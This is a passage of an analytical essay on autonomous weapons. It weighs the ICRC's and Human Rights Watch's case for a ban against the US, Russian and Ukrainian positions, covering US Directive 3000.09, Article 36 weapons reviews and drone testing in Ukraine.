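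Objects are easier to judge in advance than people. A tank will still be a military vehicle an hour after the weapon is launched, and few civilian vehicles look like one. A truck that soldiers have borrowed is harder to judge, because it is a lawful target only while they use it, and families may be fleeing in similar trucks. A person's status can change in seconds. The lawyers give the example of one soldier who is putting down his rifle to surrender and another who is about to raise his to fire. Their movements may look alike to a sensor. Governments also disagree about what some signals mean. France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate.

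But where civilians left a stretch of the front long ago, a commander can reasonably expect anyone his drone finds to be an enemy soldier, so he seems able to make the judgement before launch. Recognition software may also improve until it detects raised hands more reliably than a frightened conscript does. Human Rights Watch finds it implausible that machines could ever do what the law requires. This is the weakest part of its case because it is a forecast about technology.

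The ICRC's reply is better because it applies even where there are no civilians. Soldiers at the front are wounded, lose consciousness and surrender, and a swarm that cannot recognise this would go on striking them. Depending on how an army used the swarm, its use could breach the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors. This reply would not apply to a weapon that reliably spared the wounded, and the ICRC does not prove that nobody can build one. Its lawyers say only that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" without a significant risk of violations. The case against using today's technology on people is therefore strong, but it is more provisional for future technology.

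Opponents of a treaty argue from the same premises that existing law is enough if it already forbids the bad cases. The ICRC answers that states disagree about what the existing rules require of these weapons.

### Accountability

Human Rights Watch makes this argument most fully, as part of a victim's right to a remedy:

1. To convict someone of an unlawful killing, a court normally has to show that he intended it, or at least knew or should have known that it would happen.
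2. An autonomous weapon may kill someone unlawfully although nobody intended or could have foreseen it.
3. Punishing the machine would be pointless.
4. Some unlawful killings would therefore leave nobody to hold responsible.

Commanders can be guilty of crimes they did not order if they knew or should have known that their subordinates would commit them and failed to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch points out that this doctrine is hard to apply to machines, because an operator cannot prevent an act he could not foresee and cannot punish a drone. Suing the manufacturer may not help either. In the United States, a military contractor is generally immune from liability for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor warned of known dangers.

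The accountability gap is narrower than this suggests. In 2023 Guterres and Spoljaric themselves wrote that "States and individuals remain accountable for any violations" of the law. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is guilty. Ordinary weapons also kill people by accident, as when a shell falls short, and nobody calls that a gap in the law. A commander who sends a weapon he cannot predict into a crowded town has already broken the law, whatever the weapon hits.

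The argument still has some force, because compensation from a government does not deter the next commander as a prison sentence might. If more deaths in a war counted as software errors, fewer people would have reason to fear prosecution. In August 2026 Guterres and Spoljaric claimed more cautiously that responsibility "becomes harder to establish", which is easier to defend because it concerns evidence as well as guilt. In Zaporizhzhia, for instance, somebody chose to send the drone to a petrol station in a city, and a court could try that person if investigators identified them.

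This argument supports detailed rules better than a complete ban. If a treaty limited the area a weapon may search, a commander who exceeded the limit would break a clear rule, and a prosecutor would not need to reconstruct what the software did.

### Unpredictability

Every autonomous weapon leaves its user partly uncertain about what it will hit, even when it works perfectly. In an interview for SafeGround's *Stay In Command* (2025), an Australian podcast, a speaker giving the ICRC's view called this "the root of the problem". The ICRC (2019) had told the expert group much the same. But if that uncertainty were enough for a ban, ships would have to give up their anti-missile guns, which the ICRC accepts. Its argument for a ban concerns weapons whose workings the user does not understand:

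1. Humanitarian law forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target.
2. People cannot direct a weapon if they cannot understand, predict and explain what it will do.
3. This is true of some autonomous weapons, especially those whose software goes on learning after launch.
4. Those weapons are therefore indiscriminate, and a treaty should prohibit them expressly.

The lawyers compare using such a weapon to "blind firing". They have similar doubts about complex swarms, in which the drones react to one another and the group may behave in ways that nobody designed. A commander could then have to rely on probabilities alone.

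But commanders have only probabilities with artillery too, and "unpredictable" has no obvious threshold. When the ICRC first announced its position, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, told Defense One (2021) to expect a debate about what counts as an unpredictable weapon. The ICRC has not always helped to define the term. In the 2023 call, Spoljaric and Guterres described machine learning as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". On that description, the ban would cover almost any drone that recognises tanks with a trained neural network. Yet developers can freeze such a network after training and test it before use to measure how often it mistakes a bus for a tank.

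Test results are only reliable for conditions like those of the test, however, and an enemy will try to create different ones with decoys, disguises and false signals. A recognition error can send a drone to anything in its search area that looks enough like a tank, whereas a stray shell usually lands near where the gunner aimed. The ICRC asks for reasonable certainty about a weapon's effects. Civilian standards for factory robots, autopilots and self-driving cars already require predictability and human supervision, as the ICRC noted in 2019, and it seems fair to require the same of weapons.

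The argument is convincing against weapons that change their own targeting in flight. Whether it is convincing against weapons whose neural networks are fixed before launch depends on how many errors are too many, and the ICRC proposes no figure.

### The right to life

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary killing in both war and peace. The UN Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that interprets the Covenant, applied this rule to autonomous weapons in General Comment 36 (2019). It said that weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life, including who is legally responsible for their use. The Committee concluded that states should not develop them and put them into operation "unless it has been established" that their use conforms with that right and other international law. The Committee's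 comments are authoritative but do not bind states as a treaty does.

Human Rights Watch first applies the right to policing. An officer may use force only if it is necessary and proportionate, and may kill only as a last resort to protect life. He can judge a man's tone of voice or persuade him to put down a knife. An armed robot would have trouble with both, and the man might behave more strangely because he was facing a robot. The Committee was firmer about demonstrations than about war, saying in a separate comment in 2020 that police must never use fully autonomous weapons against an assembly.

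Autonomous weapons would probably also make more errors with some groups of people than with others. Human Rights Watch cites a study of three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from their faces. They were wrong about light-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time, but about darker-skinned women more than 20% of the time in one program and more than 34% in the other two. In another test, an AI model predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards and failed to allow for a person travelling backwards in one. Further training data only increased its confidence. None of these programs was a weapon, so the tests show how such errors arise but not how often a weapon would make them.

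In war, the right to life gives little independent reason to forbid an autonomous attack that satisfies humanitarian law's rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. The UN Human Rights Committee says that lethal force consistent with humanitarian law is generally not arbitrary. Human Rights Watch accepts that humanitarian law determines which killings in combat are arbitrary.

The Committee's "unless" puts the burden of proof on governments, which must establish that a weapon is lawful before using it. The Committee also expects states to investigate suspected unlawful killings in war and, in general, to disclose their criteria for lethal attacks. Some governments go further. According to Human Rights Watch, Algeria told a UN meeting in May 2025 that autonomous weapons "fundamentally challenge the right to life" because they remove human judgement from decisions to kill, and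 El Salvador and Ireland expressed similar concerns. The Committee's own wording supports a moratorium until governments have met the burden of proof, which is closer to what Türk asked for in June than to the outright prohibition he demanded in September.

### The ICRC's proposal, part by part

The ICRC has proposed two prohibitions and a set of limits on autonomous weapons since it first published its position in May 2021. "The aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons," it wrote in June 2026.

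One prohibition covers unpredictable weapons. It applies to both the design and the use of a weapon, because a system that behaves predictably over open water may not do so over a busy street.

The other proposed ban covers weapons designed or used to target people directly. The ICRC's main precedent is the landmine. States restricted mines in 1980 and again in 1996, and in 1997 most of them banned mines set off by a person, while mines meant for vehicles stayed legal. The ICRC wants states to act earlier this time, as they did in 1995 when they banned blinding lasers before armies had fielded them. Stop Killer Robots complained in August that the expert group had not addressed anti-personnel weapons. The draft before governments therefore lacked the rule needed to uphold Guterres and Spoljaric's "moral red line".

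The word "directly" makes this prohibition narrower than the dignity argument requires. Under the ICRC's rules, an autonomous weapon could still attack a tank with four soldiers inside. They would die without anyone having considered them as individuals, just as a soldier on foot would if such a weapon attacked him. The ICRC can defend the distinction on legal grounds, since a tank's status is easier to judge in advance than a person's. But anyone who opposes autonomous killing because of dignity alone should find Türk's broader wording more consistent with that view.

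For weapons outside the two prohibitions, the ICRC would impose several limits:

- **Type of target.** The weapon may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars, tanks and warships. A bridge or a hotel full of troops may be a lawful target for a pilot, but not for an autonomous weapon.
- **Duration and area.** The less time the weapon has and the less ground it covers, the less can change between launch and strike.
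- **Scale.** A cap on the number of strikes limits how much harm one mistaken launch can do.
- **Situation.** The army may use the weapon only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- **Human supervision.** As far as feasible, a person must be able to watch the weapon and switch it off in time. If that is not feasible, the weapon must destroy or disable itself.

The limit on situations is the most demanding, and the ICRC has tightened it. In 2021 the ICRC gave the absence of civilians as one example of a possible limit, but in its newer paper this is the limit. Taken strictly, that could forbid defences that protect civilians. Israel's Iron Dome, which Human Rights Watch lists among existing weapons with some autonomy, shoots down rockets above towns. If it fired without an operator's approval, it would break the limit whenever it intercepted a rocket above a town. States could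 write an exception for weapons that only intercept projectiles, and would almost certainly insist on one.

The ICRC's proposal also leaves out software that suggests targets for a person to approve, which the ICRC deals with separately. A treaty based on the proposal could therefore ban a drone that selects soldiers by itself but permit an officer to approve a hundred suggested targets an hour. Human Rights Watch worries that somebody who approves a suggestion every few seconds may not be deciding anything. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), it asks states to keep the speed and scale of such systems within users' "cognitive capacities", so that life-and-death decisions do not become "de facto automated".

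### Which existing weapons would go

The ban Türk called for in September would cover very little if launching or supervising a weapon counts as "human involvement". If a person must choose or approve each target, it would cover far more than the ban the ICRC proposes. The table shows how this broader ban and the ICRC's would apply to several types of weapon.

| Weapon | Türk's September wording, read broadly | ICRC proposal |
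|---|---|---|
| Ship's automatic gun against missiles | Illegal | Legal at sea, under supervision |
| Tank's automatic defence against rockets | Illegal, as its fragments can kill people nearby | Legal away from civilians |
| Drone that circles in search of radars | Illegal, as it can kill the radar's crew | Legal for a limited time and area |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Illegal | Hard to fit within the limits on target and duration |
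| Anti-personnel mine | Illegal | Illegal, as the 1997 treaty already provides for its parties |
| Drone that selects soldiers by itself | Illegal | Illegal |
| Drone with last-stage lock-on | Legal | Legal |

The broad reading would ban defences that pose very little threat to civilians, and few navies would agree to it. Mines are hard to fit into either reading. The ICRC calls them rudimentary autonomous weapons, but they are covered by separate treaties, which the ICRC's proposed rules would supplement.

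If the drone in Zaporizhzhia worked as Ukrainian officials believe, Türk's wording, read broadly, would forbid it. The ICRC's ban on targeting people would not cover it, because the software searched for objects. But the drone would break the ICRC's limits on targets and situations, since a propane tank is not military by nature and the petrol station stood among homes. With no radio link, nobody could have stopped the drone, so the ICRC's rules would have required it to have a way to disable itself.

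## The case that existing law is enough

The United States, Russia and Israel hold that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons and that states do not need a new treaty. None of the three submitted a working paper making this case to the expert group in 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists only Egypt and Türkiye as governments that submitted papers that year. The fullest versions of the argument are in older papers, American policy documents and diplomats' statements during the talks.

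The three governments have different reasons. The United States accepts that autonomous weapons need rules but wants them to be national or non-binding. In 2023 it and six allies gave the expert group draft articles that mostly restated what the law already forbids, such as autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians. Russia complained in 2017 that there were no working examples of the weapons under discussion, and in 2024 it told the UN Secretary-General that it saw no convincing grounds for new restrictions. Israel has put more weight on benefits, and its diplomats have argued for years that autonomous functions could make attacks more accurate and help armies obey the law.

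### General rules and new weapons

In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that humanitarian law applies to all kinds of weapons, including future ones. The expert group agreed by consensus in 2019 that this law applies fully to autonomous weapons. Supporters of a ban accept this too, so the dispute is about whether its general rules are specific enough.

The general rules of existing law already cover some attacks with autonomous weapons. An army that sends a drone to search a busy road, knowing that its software confuses buses with trucks, is making an indiscriminate attack, and a court could convict the commander without a special treaty. General rules also continue to apply as technology changes, whereas a treaty that defined autonomous weapons by today's sensors and software could miss the next design and would give manufacturers an incentive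 to build weapons just outside its definition.

The drawback is that armies can read a general rule very differently. One might require an officer to approve each truck, while another lets him specify only a stretch of road and a type of vehicle, and both could say they take feasible precautions. Varella (2026), a campaigner for a treaty, reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that some delegations at the expert group's March 2026 meeting opposed the term "human control" because it does not appear in existing humanitarian law. The United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

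The objection is right that the Geneva Conventions do not mention human control over weapons, and a state that accepted the term could take on a new duty. But "good faith" concerns the commander's state of mind. On its own, it might excuse an officer who honestly misunderstood what his drone would do, and it is unclear how much "care" would add. Pakistan answered that the test should be whether safeguards meet the challenges of this century, whatever words older treaties used. The ICRC wanted the text to clarify how existing rules apply and to add specific measures. These replies are strong, because governments that cannot agree whether current law requires human control can hardly claim that it settles the question.

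### Weapons reviews under Article 36

States that resist a treaty also point to Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol as a safeguard that applies before a weapon reaches the battlefield. It obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The duty covers both imported and domestically made weapons.

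More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including Russia but not the United States or Israel. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law imposes the same duty on all states. But the United States has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s under its own policy, and any state barred from using unlawful weapons has an obvious reason to check beforehand whether its weapons are lawful.

The Protocol prescribes no procedure. In practice, lawyers work with engineers, doctors and soldiers on questions such as these:

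1. Has the state joined a treaty that bans this type of weapon, as with blinding lasers?
2. Would the weapon by its nature cause needless suffering?
3. Can its users direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects?
4. Would it do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment?
5. If it is lawful only in some conditions, what limits should its users observe?

The reviewers consider the weapon's normal, expected use, since a soldier can misuse almost anything. For a drone that searches a road for trucks, the hardest question is whether its users can direct it at military targets. The reviewers would need to know how often the software mistakes a bus for a truck, including at dusk and in rain, and how it reacts to decoys. They might approve the drone for empty desert and forbid its use near towns. If engineers later trained the drone to find tractors as well, it would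 arguably need a new review.

A rigorous review could stop an unpredictable weapon before it killed anyone, which a criminal trial cannot do. But the government that wants the weapon also reviews it. Article 36 does not oblige states to publish their findings, and most keep them secret. At most a few dozen have disclosed that they have a regular review procedure. A review carried out years earlier also cannot determine whether a particular attack is proportionate.

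The expert group could have made legal reviews a firmer part of the law. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants in a January consultation objected that the chair's draft only recommended legal reviews, testing and training, when it should have required them. A government that cites its reviews as a reason to refuse a treaty should find it fairly easy to accept a binding duty to conduct them.

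### The commander who launches the weapon

In reply to fears of an accountability gap, the United States holds that the law binds the people who use a weapon and does not require the weapon itself to make legal judgements. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* sets out this position and adds that precautions may matter more when a weapon does more by itself. Russia has likewise told the expert group that responsibility lies with the official who sets an autonomous weapon's task and orders its use.

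This standard is demanding if courts apply it seriously. An officer who does not know what his drone will attack cannot blame the software afterwards. He has to narrow the search area, wait for better information or not launch the drone. The ICRC also holds the commander responsible for what he launches, so the two sides disagree mainly about what he must do.

The difficulty is proving that a commander could have foreseen a mistaken strike, which depends on what the testers found and what his instructors told him. If tests showed that the software mistakes one bus in fifty for a truck, the commander has accepted a known risk. But the law sets no threshold above which that risk becomes criminal, and armies rarely publish such results. Guidance for officers is also unfinished. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, offers five draft procedures for units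 because official doctrine does not yet supply them.

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, praises the American military's "unbroken chain of command and accountability". But its clause on accountability holds commanders responsible for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, and does not mention attacks on the wrong target.

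### Precision and defence

The same memorandum claims that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". In a 2018 paper for the expert group, the United States described how autonomy might do this. A munition that fails to find its target can disarm itself instead of exploding wherever it lands. Software can search more sensor data than a crew can and may detect civilians the crew would miss. A robot can also wait until it is clearer who is in front of it, whereas a soldier in danger may have to shoot at once. If these benefits are real, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

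But an army has to choose to use the technology in this way, and better aim does not help civilians if the commander has picked the wrong target. The drone in Zaporizhzhia, for example, would probably have hit a propane tank in a city if it had flown perfectly.

Speed is a stronger reason to keep some autonomous weapons. An anti-ship missile flying low over the sea may leave a ship's crew less than a minute to react, and a large drone attack may involve more targets than operators can approve one by one. Israel, which has faced rocket attacks for decades, has more at stake than most countries. The argument defeats a ban as broad as Türk's September wording, but it barely weakens the ICRC's narrower proposal. A few lines of text can also separate defensive systems from other autonomous weapons, as American policy already does.

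### What Directive 3000.09 requires

That policy is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

The directive defines autonomous weapons in much the usual way and expressly includes supervised weapons that an operator can override. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends largely on how precisely the operator has identified the target. A drone sent after one particular convoy is semi-autonomous because the operator has chosen a specific group of vehicles, while a drone sent after any truck of a certain model is autonomous because the operator has chosen only a general class.

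Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. By the time they approve a weapon for use, they must have checked, among other things, that:

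- it completes attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else breaks off or asks the operator for further input;
- its design and intended use take account of risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- testers have tried it in realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures;
- trained operators can understand its status and switch its functions on and off;
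- engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways;
- lawyers have completed a review.

A substantial change to the algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets requires a new approval. These requirements are serious and address some of the ICRC's concerns about limits on time and area.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against attacks that are very fast or involve many targets at once. The directive does not apply to mines or cyber weapons. The exemption for defensive systems covers only those that attack objects. A weapon that selects people would need the review, but the directive does not stop officials from approving one. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular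 weapon system". Lawfare says the belief that it does is a widespread misperception, even inside the department.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines neither "appropriate" nor "human judgment". In another 2018 paper for the expert group, the United States said that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. It said that human judgement does not require manual control of the weapon, but means that people decide how, when, where and why to use it.

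The phrase therefore does not require a person to approve each target, watch the attack or be able to call it off. An officer who confirms that only military trucks use the road that night, and then releases a drone for ten minutes, may have exercised enough judgement before launch. But a commander who had no idea what the weapon would attack could hardly meet the requirement.

American allies word their policies differently. The Cove notes that Britain requires "appropriate human oversight". Oversight suggests that somebody keeps watching after launch, whereas the American term, judgement, allows human involvement to end at launch. The word "appropriate" lets armies treat an empty sea differently from a town, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to say in advance what would break the rule.

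The directive is also an internal policy. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed it with Human Rights Watch, notes that it applies only to the Defense Department, so it would not govern a CIA drone. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need", which Human Rights Watch calls a loophole, but the separate requirements for a legal review and for human judgement remain. Congress has also included a provision on waivers in the defence act for 2026, according to LawAI.

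Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly stated in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one. After the 2023 revision, DefenseScoop (2023) found that the department was keeping quiet about them. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow its own AI guidelines. The finding does not concern the senior reviews themselves, but it is relevant because the directive incorporates the department's AI principles.

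### The overdue revision

A defence department can rewrite its own policy far more easily than a state can leave a treaty. Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell on 3 September, the day before the expert group adopted the September text. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. It may have revised the directive without publishing the change, but a 2023 law requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days.

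The memorandum tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to make sure that people can monitor and correct AI systems. Analysts disagree about what the update to the directive should change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which Kateryna Bondar co-wrote, argues that the directive should cover software that selects targets for many drones as well as the drones themselves. Just Security recommends tighter definitions rather than a wholesale overhaul. Senator Gallego's office asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops.

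The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in June, would write policy and oversight procedures for autonomous weapons into statute rather than leave them to the Pentagon. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is organising to use more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a single headquarters for the military's drone efforts is due to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

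A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic shows how much can depend on a policy's wording. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons, because it considered such models too unreliable, and the government designated the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours later. According to Varella, the contract reportedly bars the independent direction of autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But the directive requires human judgement, not human control, and American diplomats rejected the term "human control" in Geneva the following week. Read literally, the clause may therefore forbid very little. The Congressional Research Service says in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it knows of no public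 evidence that the Pentagon uses any frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon, so for now the question concerns future weapons.

### Russia's position and its drones

Russia wants to leave even more to national discretion. It has told the expert group that each state should decide how people control autonomous weapons, and that direct control by an operator is only one option. Ukrainian officials say Russia has been testing them over Zaporizhzhia.

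CSIS names another Russian drone, the V2U, and describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. But in the same paper, CSIS says no country has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that plans its own route, finds a target and chooses how to strike it. Both statements can be true only if "fully autonomous" has a narrower meaning in the first, such as a drone that selects its own target on a mission that people have planned.

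Russia can test such drones without contradicting its position that existing law governs them. But if Ukraine has described the tests correctly, Russia can no longer argue that these weapons are too hypothetical to regulate.

The tests also show how little outsiders can see of the safeguards Russia's case relies on. As a party to the First Additional Protocol, Russia had to review the new version of the Molniya before using it in Ukraine. A proper review would have considered how a drone trained to find propane tanks might behave among apartment buildings. Russia does not appear to have published a review or disclosed whether it conducted one. By Russia's own account of the law, the official who set the drone's task on 6 July and ordered the attack is responsible for it, but nobody has publicly identified him.

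## Ukraine's case for autonomous weapons in its own defence

When Türk said that Ukraine had "reportedly also field tested" autonomous weapons, he could have meant either of two reports. One is Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of the attack near Chasiv Yar in 2024, which rests on a drone developer's word. The other, which has a better source, concerns Crimea, the Ukrainian peninsula that Russia annexed in 2014. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, told The New York Times in an interview published on 31 July that Ukraine's armed forces were testing AI systems there that select targets independently.

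### The tests in Crimea

Meduza noted on 24 August that there had been no reports of deaths from these attacks. Gizmodo wrote more narrowly that the tests had caused no civilian casualties, which does not rule out military deaths. Neither outlet names the type of drone, its intended targets or how large an area it could search. Testing on the peninsula means sending a weapon into inhabited territory held by Russia.

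The lack of reported deaths is weak evidence that nobody died, because the tests took place during a large bombing campaign. In June Fedorov said that his ministry had contracted 300% more medium-range strike drones in the first four months of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *'Hell is beginning'* (2026), and Ukraine regularly used such drones against Crimea. On 3 August AP (2026) reported that an overnight Ukrainian attack on the peninsula had killed three people. The report gives no indication that any of the drones were autonomous, but people on the ground could not have known if one had picked its own target.

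Later official statements do not mention the tests. In September, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence stated in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". Soldiers said the same in October, according to Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026). In July, Danylo Tsvok, who runs the ministry's AI centre, had gone further and denied that Ukraine was building fully autonomous weapons, Euromaidan Press reported.

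These assurances are hard to reconcile with what Fedorov said. Officials may be describing only the weapons that the army has approved for general use, not experiments. Or they may count the order to launch as the human decision, in which case the assurance would be true of almost any autonomous weapon. Ukraine had apparently not published results from Crimea by early December.

### From jamming to target selection

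The military case starts with the radio link between drones and their operators, which both armies jam heavily along the front. Michael Carey's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), written for the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war institute, cites an estimate by the commander of Ukraine's drone forces that drones make movement close to suicidal within about 25 kilometres of the line on each side. Carey writes that jamming "routinely" cuts the link in this zone, though he gives no loss rate.

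Armies can counter jamming without removing the human pilot. Some connect the pilot to the drone by optical fibre, which jammers cannot block, but the cable adds weight and can snag or break. Some newer drones also cope better with interference. In April 2026 Fedorov announced that new attack drones had flown up to 25 kilometres at a training ground and hit targets under several kinds of jamming, according to Ukrinform's *New-generation Ukrainian FPV drones tested at proving ground*.

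Last-stage lock-on lets a drone finish its attack without the pilot. Seven Ukrainian companies demonstrated it in the ministry's September trial. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it after the pilot had let go of the controls. Six companies passed by succeeding in at least two of three attempts. Euromaidan Press' earlier article *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that the drones could not yet hit moving trucks, so this is a clear advance. The ministry also says that successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between January and September, but it gives no starting number, so the total may still be small.

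But lock-on doesn't help if the link fails before the pilot has found anything to mark, which an enemy can cause by jamming further from the target. Software that searches for the target by itself needs no link after launch, so the defender has to fool the camera instead of jamming the link. After Ukraine's "Spiderweb" drone attack on Russian airbases in June 2025, Russian crews painted aircraft differently and laid tyres on them, according to a researcher quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

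This reasoning is sound, but jamming makes it necessary for a drone to select its own target only when the target moves or its position isn't known in advance, as with trucks and mobile missile launchers. A bridge stays where it is, so a drone that can navigate without a link can attack it without selecting a target. According to AP (2026), Ukraine's summer campaign in Crimea hit fixed targets such as rail bridges, oil depots and power infrastructure.

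### Too few people, and a race with Russia

Ukraine also has more drones than people to fly them. Travis Metz, a Pentagon official, estimated that it would build six to seven million small attack drones in 2026, or about 500,000 a month, according to NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* (2026). If each one needs a trained pilot for its whole flight, the number of pilots limits how many Ukraine can use at the same time. A drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", told Euromaidan Press that with autonomous weapons one operator could direct strikes on several targets at once. Pilots could also work further from the front, which matters because a Russian unit called Rubicon specialises in hunting them.

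In April 2026 the software could not yet find targets as well as a good pilot. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told the same outlet that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that experienced pilots spotted, although developers had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. He expected this to improve with time. An army short of pilots might use the software anyway, because it would otherwise have drones that nobody could fly.

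Fedorov told The New York Times that robots and drones should do the fighting wherever possible, since "that is how we save the lives of our soldiers". He wants sensors, automated gun turrets and drones to replace much of the infantry at the front, where he said drones cause about 95% of Russian losses. In 2025, WhoWhatWhy reported estimates that drones caused 60 to 80% of all battlefield casualties. On either figure, Ukraine would suffer badly if Russia succeeded in jamming its drones, but both figures come from a war fought mostly with piloted drones.

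According to The Cipher Brief, some supporters believe governments are obliged to use any technology that can take soldiers out of danger, and Ukraine's leaders have reached the same conclusion. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes the military's aim as replacing soldiers in direct combat with autonomous unmanned systems. But remote-controlled drones already keep soldiers out of direct combat. Letting a drone choose its own target protects them further only if it removes the need for a pilot or gets the drone through jamming that would have stopped a piloted one. The duty to protect soldiers is therefore a better argument for robots in general than for autonomous weapons.

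Ukraine's fear of falling behind Russia predates the tests in Zaporizhzhia. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia introduced drones with machine vision in 2023, starting with the Lancet-3. Fedorov promised a Ukrainian counterpart in February 2024, and Ukrainian forces demonstrated such drones a month later. In May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of another self-homing drone, the Tyuvik. That July, Fedorov told RBC-Ukraine (2025) that pausing for even a day or a week would do Ukraine too much harm. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, a former commander-in-chief, has warned that by 2027 people will have lost some or all of their role in choosing targets, and that Ukraine must master the technology first.

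In May 2026 Fedorov called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" and said that countries that have them "will be protected", according to razomua.media. The comparison is poor. Nuclear weapons deter because a few can destroy a country and few governments can build them, whereas the drone in Zaporizhzhia carried a computer worth a few hundred dollars. Both sides in this war are developing autonomous weapons, and neither has stopped attacking.

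### Self-defence and the law

Ukrainian officials seldom set out the self-defence argument in full, but its parts are familiar. Russia invaded Ukraine with a larger army and more money. Tsvok told AP (2026) that AI was "about our survival", though he meant military AI as a whole and said that the aim was not "100% autonomy". Russia is using a Ukrainian city to test drones that appear to select their own targets. If Ukraine renounced such weapons, Russia would keep them and Ukrainians would die as a result, and no one can fairly ask a country under invasion to accept that.

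Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, said much the same in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*: "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible." This is probably right as a prediction. He added that international law would always clash with that approach to some extent, so he was not claiming that such a threat overrides the law.

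The UN Charter lets a state under attack fight back, but humanitarian law governs how it fights and binds the victim as much as the aggressor. If self-defence loosened the rules, it would loosen them for everyone, because governments almost always say they are defending themselves. Russia invoked the Charter's self-defence article when it invaded in 2022. Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), a booklet on the rules for drones, says Ukraine is responsible under international law for its forces' violations. It lists drone operators who attack unlawfully, and their commanders, among those whom courts may punish.

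The best legal support for an exception is the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The Court could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. But it also held that force used in self-defence must comply with humanitarian law, and it left the question open only for nuclear weapons. The opinion would therefore be weak support for allowing a threatened state to use any weapon it finds useful.

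Ukraine does not currently need an exception, because no treaty specifically forbids autonomous weapons. It can use them lawfully if it follows humanitarian law, but Russia's invasion does not excuse violations. Self-defence matters more as a reason to reject a new ban. Ukraine made a similar choice about anti-personnel mines in June 2025, when President Zelenskyy signed a decree to leave the 1997 treaty banning them, which Russia had never joined.

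### Whether an empty battlefield is enough

A government could try to meet the objections by using autonomous weapons only where there are hardly any civilians. Carey proposes that officers divide the battlefield into cells on a map and give each one a risk level, a maximum degree of autonomy and an expiry time. In a cell without civilians or friendly troops, a drone with a good enough test record could attack a defined type of target by itself. Near a hospital it would need a higher rating or a pilot. The crew would load the map before launch, and a drone that crossed a boundary or passed the expiry time would switch to its most restrictive mode.

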